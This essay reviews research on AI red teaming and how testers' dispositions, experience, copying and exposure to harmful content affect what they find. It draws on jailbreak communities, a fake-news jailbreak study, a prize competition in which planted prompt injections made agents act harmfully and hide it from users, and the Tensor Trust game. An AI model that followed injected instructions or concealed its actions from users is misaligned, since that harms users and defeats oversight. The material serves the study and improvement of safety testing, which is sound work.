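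The models and dates also differed. Anthropic's crowd attacked the company's early models in 2021 and 2022, the DEF CON participants attacked models from eight developers, and Google DeepMind's testers attacked a single model in 2024. The clusters reflect the models' replies as well as the testers' messages, so a model that often refuses can change which cluster a conversation falls into. One cluster, consisting largely of refusals and talk about AI training, holds 682 DEF CON conversations and only 35 from STAR.

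The DEF CON participants had some choice among the 21 challenges. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, each had 50 minutes to complete as many as possible, and the challenges appeared in random order. Extracting a hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations, while exposing a model's overcorrection in favour of minority groups drew 191. Because the order was random, position on the list can't explain the difference. Participants' tastes might explain it, but so might the difficulty of each challenge or how often participants had to start a new conversation to complete it.

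Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not produce broader coverage than structured ones, but their own counts show slightly broader coverage in the looser exercises. The calculation used earlier to show how few workers dominated Anthropic's data can also be applied to the topic clusters. It gives the equivalent of about ten equally common topics for DEF CON, eight for Anthropic and seven for STAR. STAR's narrower range isn't surprising, since the Google DeepMind team meant to concentrate on particular harms. The figures also count attempts, so they don't directly measure how many kinds of failure testers found.

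No exercise covered all the kinds of failure that users flagged. Three clusters make up 49% of the flagged conversations: advice and recommendations, images and software, and cases where the model was unable to respond. They make up only 0.6% of Anthropic's sample, 0.7% of DEF CON's and 1.3% of STAR's. Part of this gap exists because users could do things that testers could not, such as upload files, and because people complain about useless answers as well as harmful ones. Still, three very different groups of testers all spent almost no time on these topics, which suggests that how organisers define the job can matter more than whom they hire.

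### When experience supplies the subject

The instructions in *STAR* specified what testers should attack, so evidence about what testers choose to try has to come from exercises that let people draw on their own lives. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) cites earlier findings that ordinary users' personal experience of bias guides their search for it in the systems they use.

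In the Microsoft study, people with disabilities contributed to the list of harms and the test questions. One question was how a blind person can cook an egg, and a chatbot told the user to touch the hot pan. A sighted tester looking for slurs would be unlikely to ask this. Two automated filters caught only 1% and 2% of the replies that human raters called harmful.

IMDA, the Singaporean government's digital agency, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asia-Pacific countries for its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Before testing four models, the experts discussed which biases mattered most in their own countries, starting from a list of categories based on a benchmark about American biases. The Indian experts added caste and ranked it first. The Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in their country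 tends to favour the old over the young. Outsiders could have learned about these biases from books, but only if they had known to look for them.

There was no team of outsiders for comparison, and the organisers awarded bonus points for covering more categories, which would have encouraged any team to search broadly. Nationality is also a crude way to match testers to a group. The South Korean experts gave priority to gender, geography and physical appearance, and IMDA's summary of their concerns does not mention the prestige of a person's university. Yet *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes university prestige as a source of discrimination in hiring, friendship and marriage throughout the country. Academic experts may seldom have experienced this discrimination themselves.

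### Graduates of regional Korean universities

Kim and colleagues, most of them at the Korean university KAIST, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans call such a university *jibangdae*, a derogatory word that implies its students are less able. After a short lesson on AI bias, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

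Participants typically began with a situation they had experienced, heard about or feared. One, a private tutor, had learned from older students that parents in a competitive district wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He wondered how such parents really talked and built a scene around them. Another set attacks in an interview, an online forum and a blind date, all situations where a Korean might be judged by their university. Many added invented details to real incidents.

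They also used their experience to decide when to ask a follow-up question. If a reply caused the same unease as a remark they had once heard in person, they took it as a sign that there was more to find. In this way, experience could plausibly help testers elicit failures as well as try to. One participant thought that someone who had not lived with the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions".

The study can't show whether that is true, because it had no out-group comparison. Graduates of elite universities in Seoul also know the prejudice, and some will have voiced it, so they might have written equally convincing scenes. The researchers also gave participants templates adapted from published red-teaming methods. Most kept these open throughout, and participants improved quickly after their first success, so they learned some of their skill during the study. The result for attackers in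 *STAR* is another reason for caution, although its testers had less freedom to use what they knew.

The 63% success rate depends on the participants' own judgment. They often counted it as harmful when the chatbot failed to challenge a biased remark, a kind of failure that outsiders seemed more likely to flag in *STAR*. But when statistics seemed to support the stereotype, many put their feelings aside and classified the reply as safe, because they thought a fair assessor should. Someone afraid of seeming biased in favour of their own group may set a higher threshold for harm than an outsider would.

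Kim and colleagues report one correlation that comes close to linking disposition with findings. Participants with greater "bias detection sensitivity", a measure the paper does not explain, had more successful attacks (r = 0.49). With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.77, so the true relationship could be negligible or strong. The correlation may also be circular, because a person who readily sees bias in a reply will record more successes even if the chatbot treats everyone alike.

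### What the attacks did to the testers

Participants filled in standard questionnaires before and after the 45 minutes. Kim and colleagues report the changes as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A d of 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Measure | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotion | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
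| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 |

Individual self-esteem and positive emotion did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because their reactions were worrying, and one person asked to stop ten minutes early. The study had no control group, so it's impossible to tell how much of the distress came from seeing one's own group insulted rather than from reading hateful text in general. The researchers also didn't check whether the effects lasted.

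The gains appeared in the interviews but not in the questionnaires. Participants described pride in a successful attack, a better understanding of how chatbots absorb prejudice and a feeling that they were protecting others like them. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short.

Such mixed feelings could affect what a tester finds. A sense of mission should help someone persist, but one participant felt more relief when an attack failed than when it succeeded, and another hesitated because writing prejudiced prompts conflicted with her values. A few began to believe the chatbot, reasoning that it had learned what people privately think. A tester who accepts a stereotype as fact has less reason to report it as a failure.

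### How welfare screening selects testers

The precautions in the Korean study also determined who could take part. The recruitment notice warned of offensive content, which would have put off some people. Of the 117 who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven who reported any symptom of hyperarousal, a state of heightened alertness that can follow trauma. They also asked applicants to describe negative feelings the stereotype had caused them, to make sure participants had relevant experience. They don't say how they chose 20 from the remaining 110.

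This was a reasonable way to protect people, but it also selected testers by disposition. The study favoured people who remembered being hurt by the stereotype, had no symptoms as a result, and were willing to face it again. Any finding about "targets of the stereotype" is therefore about that narrower group. The study may have left out the people with the worst experiences, who might have known of failures that nobody else thought to look for. They might equally have found the task too upsetting to do well.

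Screening also makes the effect of tolerance harder to study. If everyone who might react badly stays away, the remaining testers will differ less in tolerance, and its correlation with findings will tend to look weaker than in the whole population. Less formal safeguards can have the same effect. *STAR* let participants opt out of tasks, and the raters in the Microsoft study could skip categories that upset them. Neither paper reports who used these options or for which material, so a reader can't tell whether the most sensitive people ended up judging the mildest cases.

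A developer can use some people's knowledge without asking them to attack the model. Someone who can't sit through 45 minutes of abuse may still be able to name the situations in which it occurs. At Microsoft, more than 100 people with disabilities attended hour-long workshops to help identify harms, and a much smaller team wrote the test questions.

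## Hobbyists, prize competitors and novices

The Korean graduates attacked a prejudice they knew from their own lives. Many of the people who became known for attacking AI models had no personal stake in the failures they found and just enjoyed making a model misbehave. If an adversarial temperament affects coverage, these people should find different failures from other testers, even after allowing for practice and for what attackers learn from one another.

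### Attacking chatbots for fun

Soon after ChatGPT came out, people began using Twitter and Reddit to share ways around its safeguards. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people from this scene in December 2022 and January 2023. They first contacted the most active people in online discussions, then asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not, but only four agreed to talk.

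The study aimed to describe the activity, not to test a hypothesis about it. The researchers labelled more than 2,000 passages in the interviews, grouped the labels into themes and based their account on those themes. They deliberately avoided exact counts. In their paper, "most" means more than 14 people, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, and "some" means 4 to 6.

Most participants attacked models in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described a sort of trance in which he tried variation after variation and spent an hour or two on something he had not meant to test. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems publicly. Some red teamed for a living, and many liked the online attention a good example brought them.

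Someone who keeps attacking a model for hours without pay has roughly the disposition that should help elicit failures. But people can enjoy different things about an attack. One participant wanted a model to write a fight between two fictional characters, and was far more entertained when it had them discuss their feelings and hug. Another described jailbreaking as a game of making the model generate anything you want. The interviews don't test how these preferences affect results, but people who enjoy surprises will probably drift between subjects and find more kinds of failure, while people who enjoy winning will probably stay with one target and find failures that take more effort.

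They also do not show that enthusiasm affects what people find. The researchers chose participants because they were active, so they had no unenthusiastic testers for comparison, and they did not count the failures each person found.

### Which failures they cared about

Several participants doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, was the worst thing a model could produce. One thought preventing it mattered commercially but was less sure it had any deeper importance. Another did not care whether a model said racist things. He wanted to know whether developers can stop a model from doing something when they try, and any forbidden output would let him test that.

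Some participants played games in which they tried to make a model suggest crimes, tax evasion, cannibalism or ways to raise the dead. An explanation of how to raise the dead may show that the model's safeguards failed, but it won't hurt anyone. Someone who tests playfully may find many ways past a safeguard but few kinds of harm.

Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, most often tried to elicit discrimination and hate speech. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed most often mentioned misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of taking over any system that accepts ordinary language. Inie and colleagues' list of harms shows only two people mentioning bias. This could be a difference in disposition, but Anthropic had asked its workers for offensive output. Inie and colleagues did not ask directly about harms, so participants may have had concerns they never mentioned.

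One participant defined red teaming as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. People who think of it this way will tend to look for safeguards to get around, but some serious failures occur without bypassing any. Another participant found one by behaving like an ordinary user. He told a model meant to act as a counsellor about his problems, "nothing crazy", and it suggested that he kill himself.

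Most interviewees had no organised way of recording their prompts or the model's outputs, though many thought they should have one. They kept scattered notes and shared screenshots. This fits the suspicion that people who attack models for pleasure find record-keeping dull, but it is weak evidence, since there were no common standards for such records at the time and plenty of people keep bad notes. Interviewees shared some of their findings with online audiences, which tend to reward funny or shocking examples, so a dull but dangerous failure could easily go unposted.

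### Research on hackers' personalities

Researchers were studying hackers' motives and personalities well before anyone red teamed a chatbot. Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, draw on two such studies. Marcus Rogers's 2006 taxonomy of hackers covers curiosity, status, ideology and thrill-seeking as motives. Joana Gaia and colleagues, in a 2021 study of "dark traits", examined what attracts people to ethical, ambiguous and illegal hacking. (Psychologists usually count Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy as the dark traits.)

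This research concerns why people hack, so it may help predict who will apply to join a red team, but it doesn't imply that a narcissistic tester will find different flaws from a modest one with the same training. Older kinds of hacking also required much technical knowledge, while anyone who can write can attack a chatbot, so the two may attract different people.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues experimented on a small AI model rather than on people. While it solved security puzzles, they pushed its internal activity towards patterns associated with particular emotions. A blend meant to resemble an aggressive hacker, with pride, defiance and contempt, lowered its score by 2.7 percentage points. Calm raised it by roughly two points, a gain small enough to be chance. Neither result helps much in choosing human testers.

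### Novices and experts on one task

If practice explains what attackers find, experienced people should succeed more often than beginners. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested this with 92 people recruited through social media and word of mouth. Participants rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the 46 who chose 1 to 5 as novices and the 46 who chose 6 to 10 as experts. All had used ChatGPT before, and nearly two-thirds were aged 18 to 25.

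Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, to help write a believable fake news story. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card. The researchers showed them no examples beforehand and told them not to communicate with others.

The experts tended to get more detailed responses and to succeed more than once, while some novices never succeeded. One reason is that novices often started by simply asking for the fake story, which never worked. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices tried this, compared with 11 of the 46 experts.

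Nearly all the experts imitated jailbreaks already in circulation. The paper puts this at 41 experts, or 95.3%, but 41 out of 46 is 89%. The percentage would be correct for a group of 43, so perhaps the calculation left out three people.

Yu and colleagues judged the novices' attempts to be more varied, possibly because novices had fewer examples in mind to copy. Some novices came up with an approach that was not in the researchers' collection of existing jailbreaks, and everyone who tried it succeeded at least once. This suggests that a team of experts could miss failures that a few novices would find.

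However, the researchers reached this judgment by reading the attempts, and they report no measure of variety. The novices also failed more often, which might explain the variety more simply than fresh thinking does. People who keep failing have to try something else, while those whose first idea works have little reason to. Comparing only each participant's first few attempts would help to separate these explanations.

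The labels "novice" and "expert" are also a little misleading because they rest on self-ratings, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge are subjective. A person who chooses 7 out of 10 may know a lot about jailbreaking or may just be confident, and confidence is a disposition. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, so the "experts" were probably closer to keen amateurs than to professionals.

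Persistence also complicates the comparison. Participants could stop at any time, so their total successes depend on how long they continued as well as on ability. The researchers recorded the time of every prompt, so they could have checked who carried on after a success and who gave up after a few refusals. That would have given them a rough measure of adversarial temperament based on behaviour instead of a questionnaire.

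Participants had only one request to work on, so the experiment provides evidence about eliciting failures but not about which topics novices or experts would have tried.

Yu and colleagues then gave 766 of the failed attempts to an automated system, which revised each one up to 100 times and turned 729 of them (95%) into successes. This weakens the case for developers to choose testers by skill, because a beginner could supply an unusual idea and a program could keep revising it. But the system made the same few kinds of revision to every attempt, so its finished attacks may have been more alike than the originals.

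### Fifty busy people in a prize competition

Prize competitions attract people who are willing to attack AI models for much longer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by the company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The targets were 13 models acting as agents that could use tools, edit code or operate a computer. Entrants had to plant instructions, a technique called prompt injection, to make an agent do something harmful and usually also hide this from its user. The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded.

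The fifty busiest people made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 79 for each of the other 414. This is equivalent to at most about 64 equally busy people, by the calculation used for Anthropic's crowd, whose activity was similarly concentrated.

Dziemian and colleagues write that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, but their figures may reflect persistence more than skill. The top fifty participants by attempts made about 88% of all attempts, and the top fifty by successes had about 88% of all successes. If these are the same people, they succeeded about 3.2% of the time, the same rate as everyone else, and found more failures because they tried more often. This inference is rough because the two lists may contain different people, and the busiest entrants may have chosen harder targets. Small errors in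 the shares would also change the result. If the true figures were 90% of successes and 87% of attempts, the top fifty would have succeeded 3.3% of the time and the rest 2.4%.

Persistence did lead to more successful attacks. For every model, their number grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of leveling off. But a new success doesn't necessarily reveal a new kind of failure. For several models, the count rose faster at some stage, possibly because entrants were reusing an effective approach that someone had found.

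The entrants also relied heavily on a few strategies. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of four per attempt. The most common strategy appeared in 138,511 attempts, about half of the total, and the least common in 1,152. How often a strategy was used did not closely match how often it worked. The most common strategy worked 3.5% of the time, while the most successful one worked 4.3% of the time but appeared in a tenth as many attempts. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a person who repeats one strategy many times can distort these figures.

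Individuals mattered more clearly in the search for attacks that work across several scenarios and models. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that did so, and four of the groups each came entirely from one person. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Had that person not entered, the organisers might have missed it, though another entrant might have found it eventually, since many knew the same techniques. The paper reports nothing that would show whether these four people were unusually stubborn, unusually knowledgeable or lucky.

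Enjoying a challenge could also change which failures a tester finds. The 44 sampled attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked against the other 12 models at rates from 44% to 81%, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked against Opus. A tester drawn to the hardest model may therefore find weaknesses that many models share, while one who prefers easy wins will mostly find weaknesses that matter only for weak models.

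### Whether it mattered who attacked which model

When a few people do most of the work, a model could look weak just because those people chose to target it. Dziemian and colleagues give some evidence against this. Most models drew 130 to 160 attackers, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% with no clear correlation with the number of attackers. The organisers also hid the models' names and gave each entrant a different set of aliases, so nobody could easily single out a company they disliked. The researchers conclude that the success rates differ because of the models rather than uneven attention.

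That is probably right for the large gaps between models, but the number of attackers is a poor measure of how much attention each model received. Most of the 464 entrants made few attempts, so how the busiest fifty divided their time matters more. The number of attempts varied by model, with about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5. With only 13 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

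As with Anthropic's crowd, a reliable ranking of the models doesn't rule out failures that every tester overlooked.

Dziemian and colleagues, like Inie and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, report no measurements of personality. A competition looks like a good place to take them, because it attracts hundreds of people and logs everything they do. The number of people needed to detect a correlation r between a trait and, for example, the number of kinds of failure that each person finds is roughly:

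n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

The 1.96 stands for the usual 5% significance threshold, the 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and artanh is a function that makes correlations easier to compare. Detecting a modest correlation of 0.2 requires about 194 people, and Gray Swan had more than twice that many. But if only the fifty most active people made enough attempts to give a meaningful count, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.39 or more, which would be strong for a personality trait. Organisers could address this by asking many more people to complete a fixed number of attempts.

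### How attacks spread between players

Attackers also learn from one another. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed said the active community was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter, who adopted each other's ideas and bounced them around like improvising actors. Researchers can follow this copying in detail in an online game.

For *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) built a game in which a language model guards each player's virtual bank account. Players write instructions for their own guard and try to talk their way past other people's. They can also read every attack against their account and see whether it worked. The designers meant this to help players repair their defences, but players also borrowed the attacks they read. Over nine weeks, one strategy after another spread through the game in a way Toyer and colleagues describe as "viral".

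In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used eight months of records from the game to measure this copying. They compared each attack a player received with about five others that were circulating among similar players at the same time but never reached that player. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players used 10.0% against someone else within a week, compared with 0.7% of attacks that had failed against them and 0.03% of attacks they had not received. Most copying of successful attacks happened within a day.

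Receiving an attack may not have caused a player to use it, since attacks weren't randomly assigned and the data don't show whether players opened them. But if players had learned from their attackers in some other way, such as through a shared chat group, they should also have picked up the attackers' other texts. They used those no more often than the comparison texts, so they more likely copied from the record of attacks they had received.

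Chen and colleagues also traced where the texts of about 300,000 attacks came from:

| Origin of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Attacker had received a near-copy | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Others had used it earlier, but attacker had not received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Attacker was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |

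Attacks that players had received before using them succeeded four times as often as attacks that were new to the game. Much of this advantage comes from selection, since players mostly copied attacks that had already worked on them. Success rates therefore overstate the skill of players who copy. Every attack they copied began as another player's experiment, and most such experiments failed.

The most active attackers copied the most. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, a successful attack was only 0.4 percentage points more likely to be reused than a failed one. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 points. Long experience added little once the researchers allowed for recent activity. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 laboratory study in which people with more hacking experience hacked more efficiently, but efficiency is different from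 copying, and players can only reuse attacks if they are attacking.

This makes it harder to argue that an adversarial temperament leads people to find different failures. People who love attacking will attack more often, and the most frequent attackers in Tensor Trust were the most likely to copy other players' attacks. Their enthusiasm may lead them to the same failures as other enthusiasts. But the game used virtual money and 2023 models, and Gray Swan's competitors could not read each other's attempts in the same way, so the rate of copying may be quite different elsewhere.

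### What copying does to coverage

Suppose ten testers each have a 10% chance of finding a certain failure. If they work independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one finds it. If five of them only repeat what the other five do, the chance falls to 41%.

Copying also has benefits. Toyer and colleagues saw players combine strategies from several successful attacks into stronger ones, which can expose failures that no one would have found alone. But players seldom reused attacks that had failed against their own defences. An attack that fails against one defence might work against another, and if everyone drops it after one failure, nobody will learn whether it does.

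Soon after releasing Tensor Trust, its organisers noticed top players reusing the same attacks on weakly defended accounts. To counter this, they sorted accounts into three ranks and restricted what players could write when attacking an account ranked below their own. Yu and colleagues simply told participants to work alone, but nearly all of their experts still imitated existing jailbreaks, presumably because they had seen them before the study.

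The same is likely true of professionals. A member of a professional red team told Inie and colleagues that the team had started from an academic framework, then went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users were doing. Professional red teamers from different employers also shared an invitation-only chat group. A developer that hires two firms to get independent findings may therefore get much the same attacks from both. Keeping testers apart during an exercise doesn't remove the influence of what they have all read beforehand. This is a good reason to include a few people who haven't read it, even though there is little evidence that novices search more widely.

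## What repeated exposure does to content moderators' judgment

Newcomers to red teaming may differ from veterans in both their reactions to disturbing output and the attacks they have read about. AI red teaming is a young occupation, so most of the evidence on desensitization comes from content moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift.

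Some people do both content moderation and AI red teaming, and the two jobs involve similar material. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content moderators, data labelers and AI red teamers in 2023 for *AURA*, and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed were red teamers, and four of the nine also moderated content and labeled data. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) list graphic violence, hate speech, self-harm and child abuse among the concerns that red teams share with moderators. They also recall the rule that guided much early moderation on social media, "Feel bad? Take it down". A moderator who follows that rule will miss harmful content that no longer upsets them.

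### What moderators report about themselves

Most research on moderators measures how they feel. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 moderators at an international entertainment company, about 80% of those it employed. On standard questionnaires, about a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress and 29% had low wellbeing.

Moderators who said they saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher for distress, on a 40-point scale, than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also scored nearly 9 points higher for secondary trauma, the symptoms people can develop from exposure to others' suffering, on a scale from 17 to 85. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often or never. Scores therefore seem to jump with daily exposure rather than rise steadily with frequency, although Spence and DeMarco call the pattern a dose-response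 effect.

The survey measured exposure to content that moderators themselves found distressing, which makes desensitization hard to study. A moderator who has stopped minding gore could see it every day and report no exposure. Some of the link between exposure and distress may therefore come from differences in tolerance. Of the 46 people who reported daily exposure, 16 still had healthy or low distress scores, and Spence and DeMarco suggest that some people are naturally more resilient. That may be right, but a single survey can't distinguish people who were resilient when they started from those who became resilient on the job, and it leaves out everyone who had already quit.

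Spence and DeMarco summarise an earlier interview study in which moderators described cynicism, desensitization and detachment. Zhang and colleagues heard similar accounts, including one from a worker who felt less empathy and compassion. But they also heard from one person who could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts that involved gore or crimes against children, and from another who felt both hardened and hypersensitive. Exposure may weaken some people's reactions, strengthen others', or do both to the same person on different subjects.

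Only one of these accounts concerns accuracy. An interviewee, apparently a moderator, told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content reduced its effect on them but could cloud their judgment. This is one person's impression, and people whose standards have drifted have trouble noticing the change.

None of these surveys measured how accurately moderators made decisions, and distress scores are a poor substitute. A moderator may judge accurately despite being distressed. If a company's distress scores fall over a year, its support may be working, or its staff may have stopped reacting and may be missing a good deal. Even *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, which followed moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months, tracked only how they said they felt. Distress could still affect accuracy indirectly. In Zhang and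 colleagues' survey, people who worked longer without a break slept worse (r = 0.43), and tired people presumably make more mistakes.

### Threshold and sensitivity

Exposure could raise a rater's threshold for flagging an output, or it could reduce the rater's ability to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two effects. A UNSW teaching page describes a 2008 experiment in which people with and without schizophrenia looked for happy faces. Using this method, the researchers showed that the groups differed in how well they recognised the faces, regardless of how inclined they were to answer "yes".

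The theory assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how harmful it is. These impressions vary, but harmful outputs seem worse on average than harmless ones. The rater flags every output that seems worse than some cut-off. The hit rate is the share of harmful outputs that the rater flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the rater flags. From these come a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of threshold, c:

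d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%. d′ is the distance between the average harmful output and the average harmless one, as the rater sees them. c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between those averages, and a positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag.

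A rater who catches 84% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones has a sensitivity (d′) of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a threshold (c) of 0. The table shows how this rater's results change if only the threshold rises or only sensitivity falls. The last column assumes that 100 of every 1,000 outputs are harmful.

| Rater | d′ | c | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Flags per 1,000 outputs |
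|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | about 230 |
| After the threshold rises | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | about 130 |
| After sensitivity falls | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | about 350 |

A higher threshold for flagging and a lower sensitivity to harm each make the rater miss 31% of harmful outputs, up from 16%. But if these flags determine the attack success rate, the higher threshold would make an unchanged model look much safer, and a developer would probably credit the apparent improvement to training. Lower sensitivity would make the same model look much more dangerous, because the rater would also flag more harmless outputs.

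The remedies also differ. A rater whose threshold has risen can still tell harmful from harmless, so showing them examples of borderline failures and asking them to flag more readily may be enough. If c returns to 0, their hit and false-alarm rates return to their original values. The same advice would produce too many false alarms from a rater whose sensitivity has fallen. With a d′ of 1, that rater would have to flag half of the harmless outputs to catch 84% of the harmful ones again. Rest, training, clearer rules or a second opinion would make more sense.

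Exposure could also lower a moderator's threshold for flagging content. The people who told Zhang and colleagues that they had become hypersensitive might flag more than they used to. With a threshold (c) of −0.5, the rater in the table would catch 93% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 31% of harmless ones.

### Repeated claims seem truer

The best evidence on moderators' judgment comes from experiments on whether they believe what they read. Some former moderators told the news site The Verge that their work had gradually made them doubt that parts of the Holocaust happened or that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. These accounts can't show that exposure was the cause, so Lin, Savio and colleagues ran experiments with moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, at the outsourcing company TaskUs (*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*,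 2024).

In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After a distracting task, they rated the accuracy of those 16 and of 32 new ones. They judged 45.3% of the new headlines true, compared with 48.5% of those they had already seen. The increase was about the same for true and false headlines.

This looks like a change in threshold. If calling a headline false counts as flagging it, the moderators became a little more reluctant to flag familiar headlines but not noticeably worse at telling true from false. The change is small, equivalent to a rise in c of roughly 0.1 (a fifth of the rise in the table), but it followed a single earlier viewing.

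A second experiment, with 239 moderators, tested a remedy. Some moderators rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them, and repetition no longer made false headlines more believable to them. Asking whether each claim is true may therefore give raters some protection. A red teamer trying to get a model to repeat a conspiracy theory is probably thinking about whether the attack will work, which is closer to the situation of the moderators who rated interest.

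Lin and colleagues also measured dispositions, which few studies of moderators or red teamers have done. In the first experiment, moderators who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded, analytic thinking were better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones. So were those who were more worried about COVID-19, especially when they had seen the headlines before. This suggests that thinking style and concern about a subject may both go with a better ability to tell true from false. But Lin and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and they measured the traits after the exposure. People who worry about a disease also tend to read about it, so knowledge could explain why the more worried moderators did better.

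### Repeated wrongdoing seems less unethical

A rater who believes an output is real or accurate still has to decide how bad it is. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, who judged a misdeed less severely after reading an identical description of it several times. The readings were only minutes apart.

Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect holds in everyday life. For 15 days they texted headlines to 607 American adults. Eight of the headlines described invented corporate misdeeds, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. On day 16, participants rated how unethical these and eight new misdeeds were on a scale from 0 to 100. By then, they had seen each repeated headline between two and 16 times.

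Participants condemned repeated misdeeds slightly less than new ones, with average scores of 79.40 and 80.85. The difference was statistically significant but small (d = 0.12), about half the size found in laboratory studies. Lower anger accounted for most of the difference, which is consistent with desensitization, and a smaller part came from the misdeeds seeming less unusual. Participants also thought the repeated headlines were more likely to be true.

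Each doubling of the number of viewings lowered the unethicality rating by about 0.55 points, so early viewings had more effect than later ones. If that pattern continued beyond the 16 viewings tested, a thousand viewings of one headline would lower its rating by about 5.5 points, and people would still regard slapping a baby as very wrong. Such a shift would matter mainly for borderline outputs.

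Every headline that participants rated described wrongdoing, so the experiment can't show whether repetition changed their threshold for condemning behaviour or their sensitivity to the difference between bad acts and harmless ones. A higher threshold would also lower ratings of how wrong innocent behaviour is, while reduced sensitivity would lower only the ratings of misdeeds.

It also tested repetition of identical text. Pillai and colleagues expect people to become less sensitive to a misdeed even when the description changes, but they didn't test this, or whether reading about one company's cruelty to animals makes another company's cruelty seem less serious. Moderators mostly need to worry about this broader kind of desensitization, since much of what they see is new. Red teamers, however, often try dozens of variations on one request and read nearly the same reply each time, which is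 closer to what the participants did.

Repeated exposure seems to reliably make moral judgments more lenient. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, found the effect again with a larger and newer set of false headlines. They also asked some participants to judge the headlines' accuracy, the kind of prompt that had protected the TaskUs moderators from believing false claims, but found too little evidence to say whether it changed moral judgments. Such prompts may therefore not prevent moderators from becoming more lenient.

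Knowing how other people reacted may help more. *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025) reports five experiments, with 3,939 participants, on news of misdeeds that reached people from several sources. Repetition usually reduced condemnation. But when participants were told that more than a million people had reacted negatively to each repeated misdeed, they no longer judged it more leniently, although their emotional reactions were still weaker. This suggests that a rater can feel little and still judge strictly when reminded of how others see the matter. Discussing borderline outputs with colleagues might help red teamers in the same way, provided that the colleagues haven't all become desensitized too.

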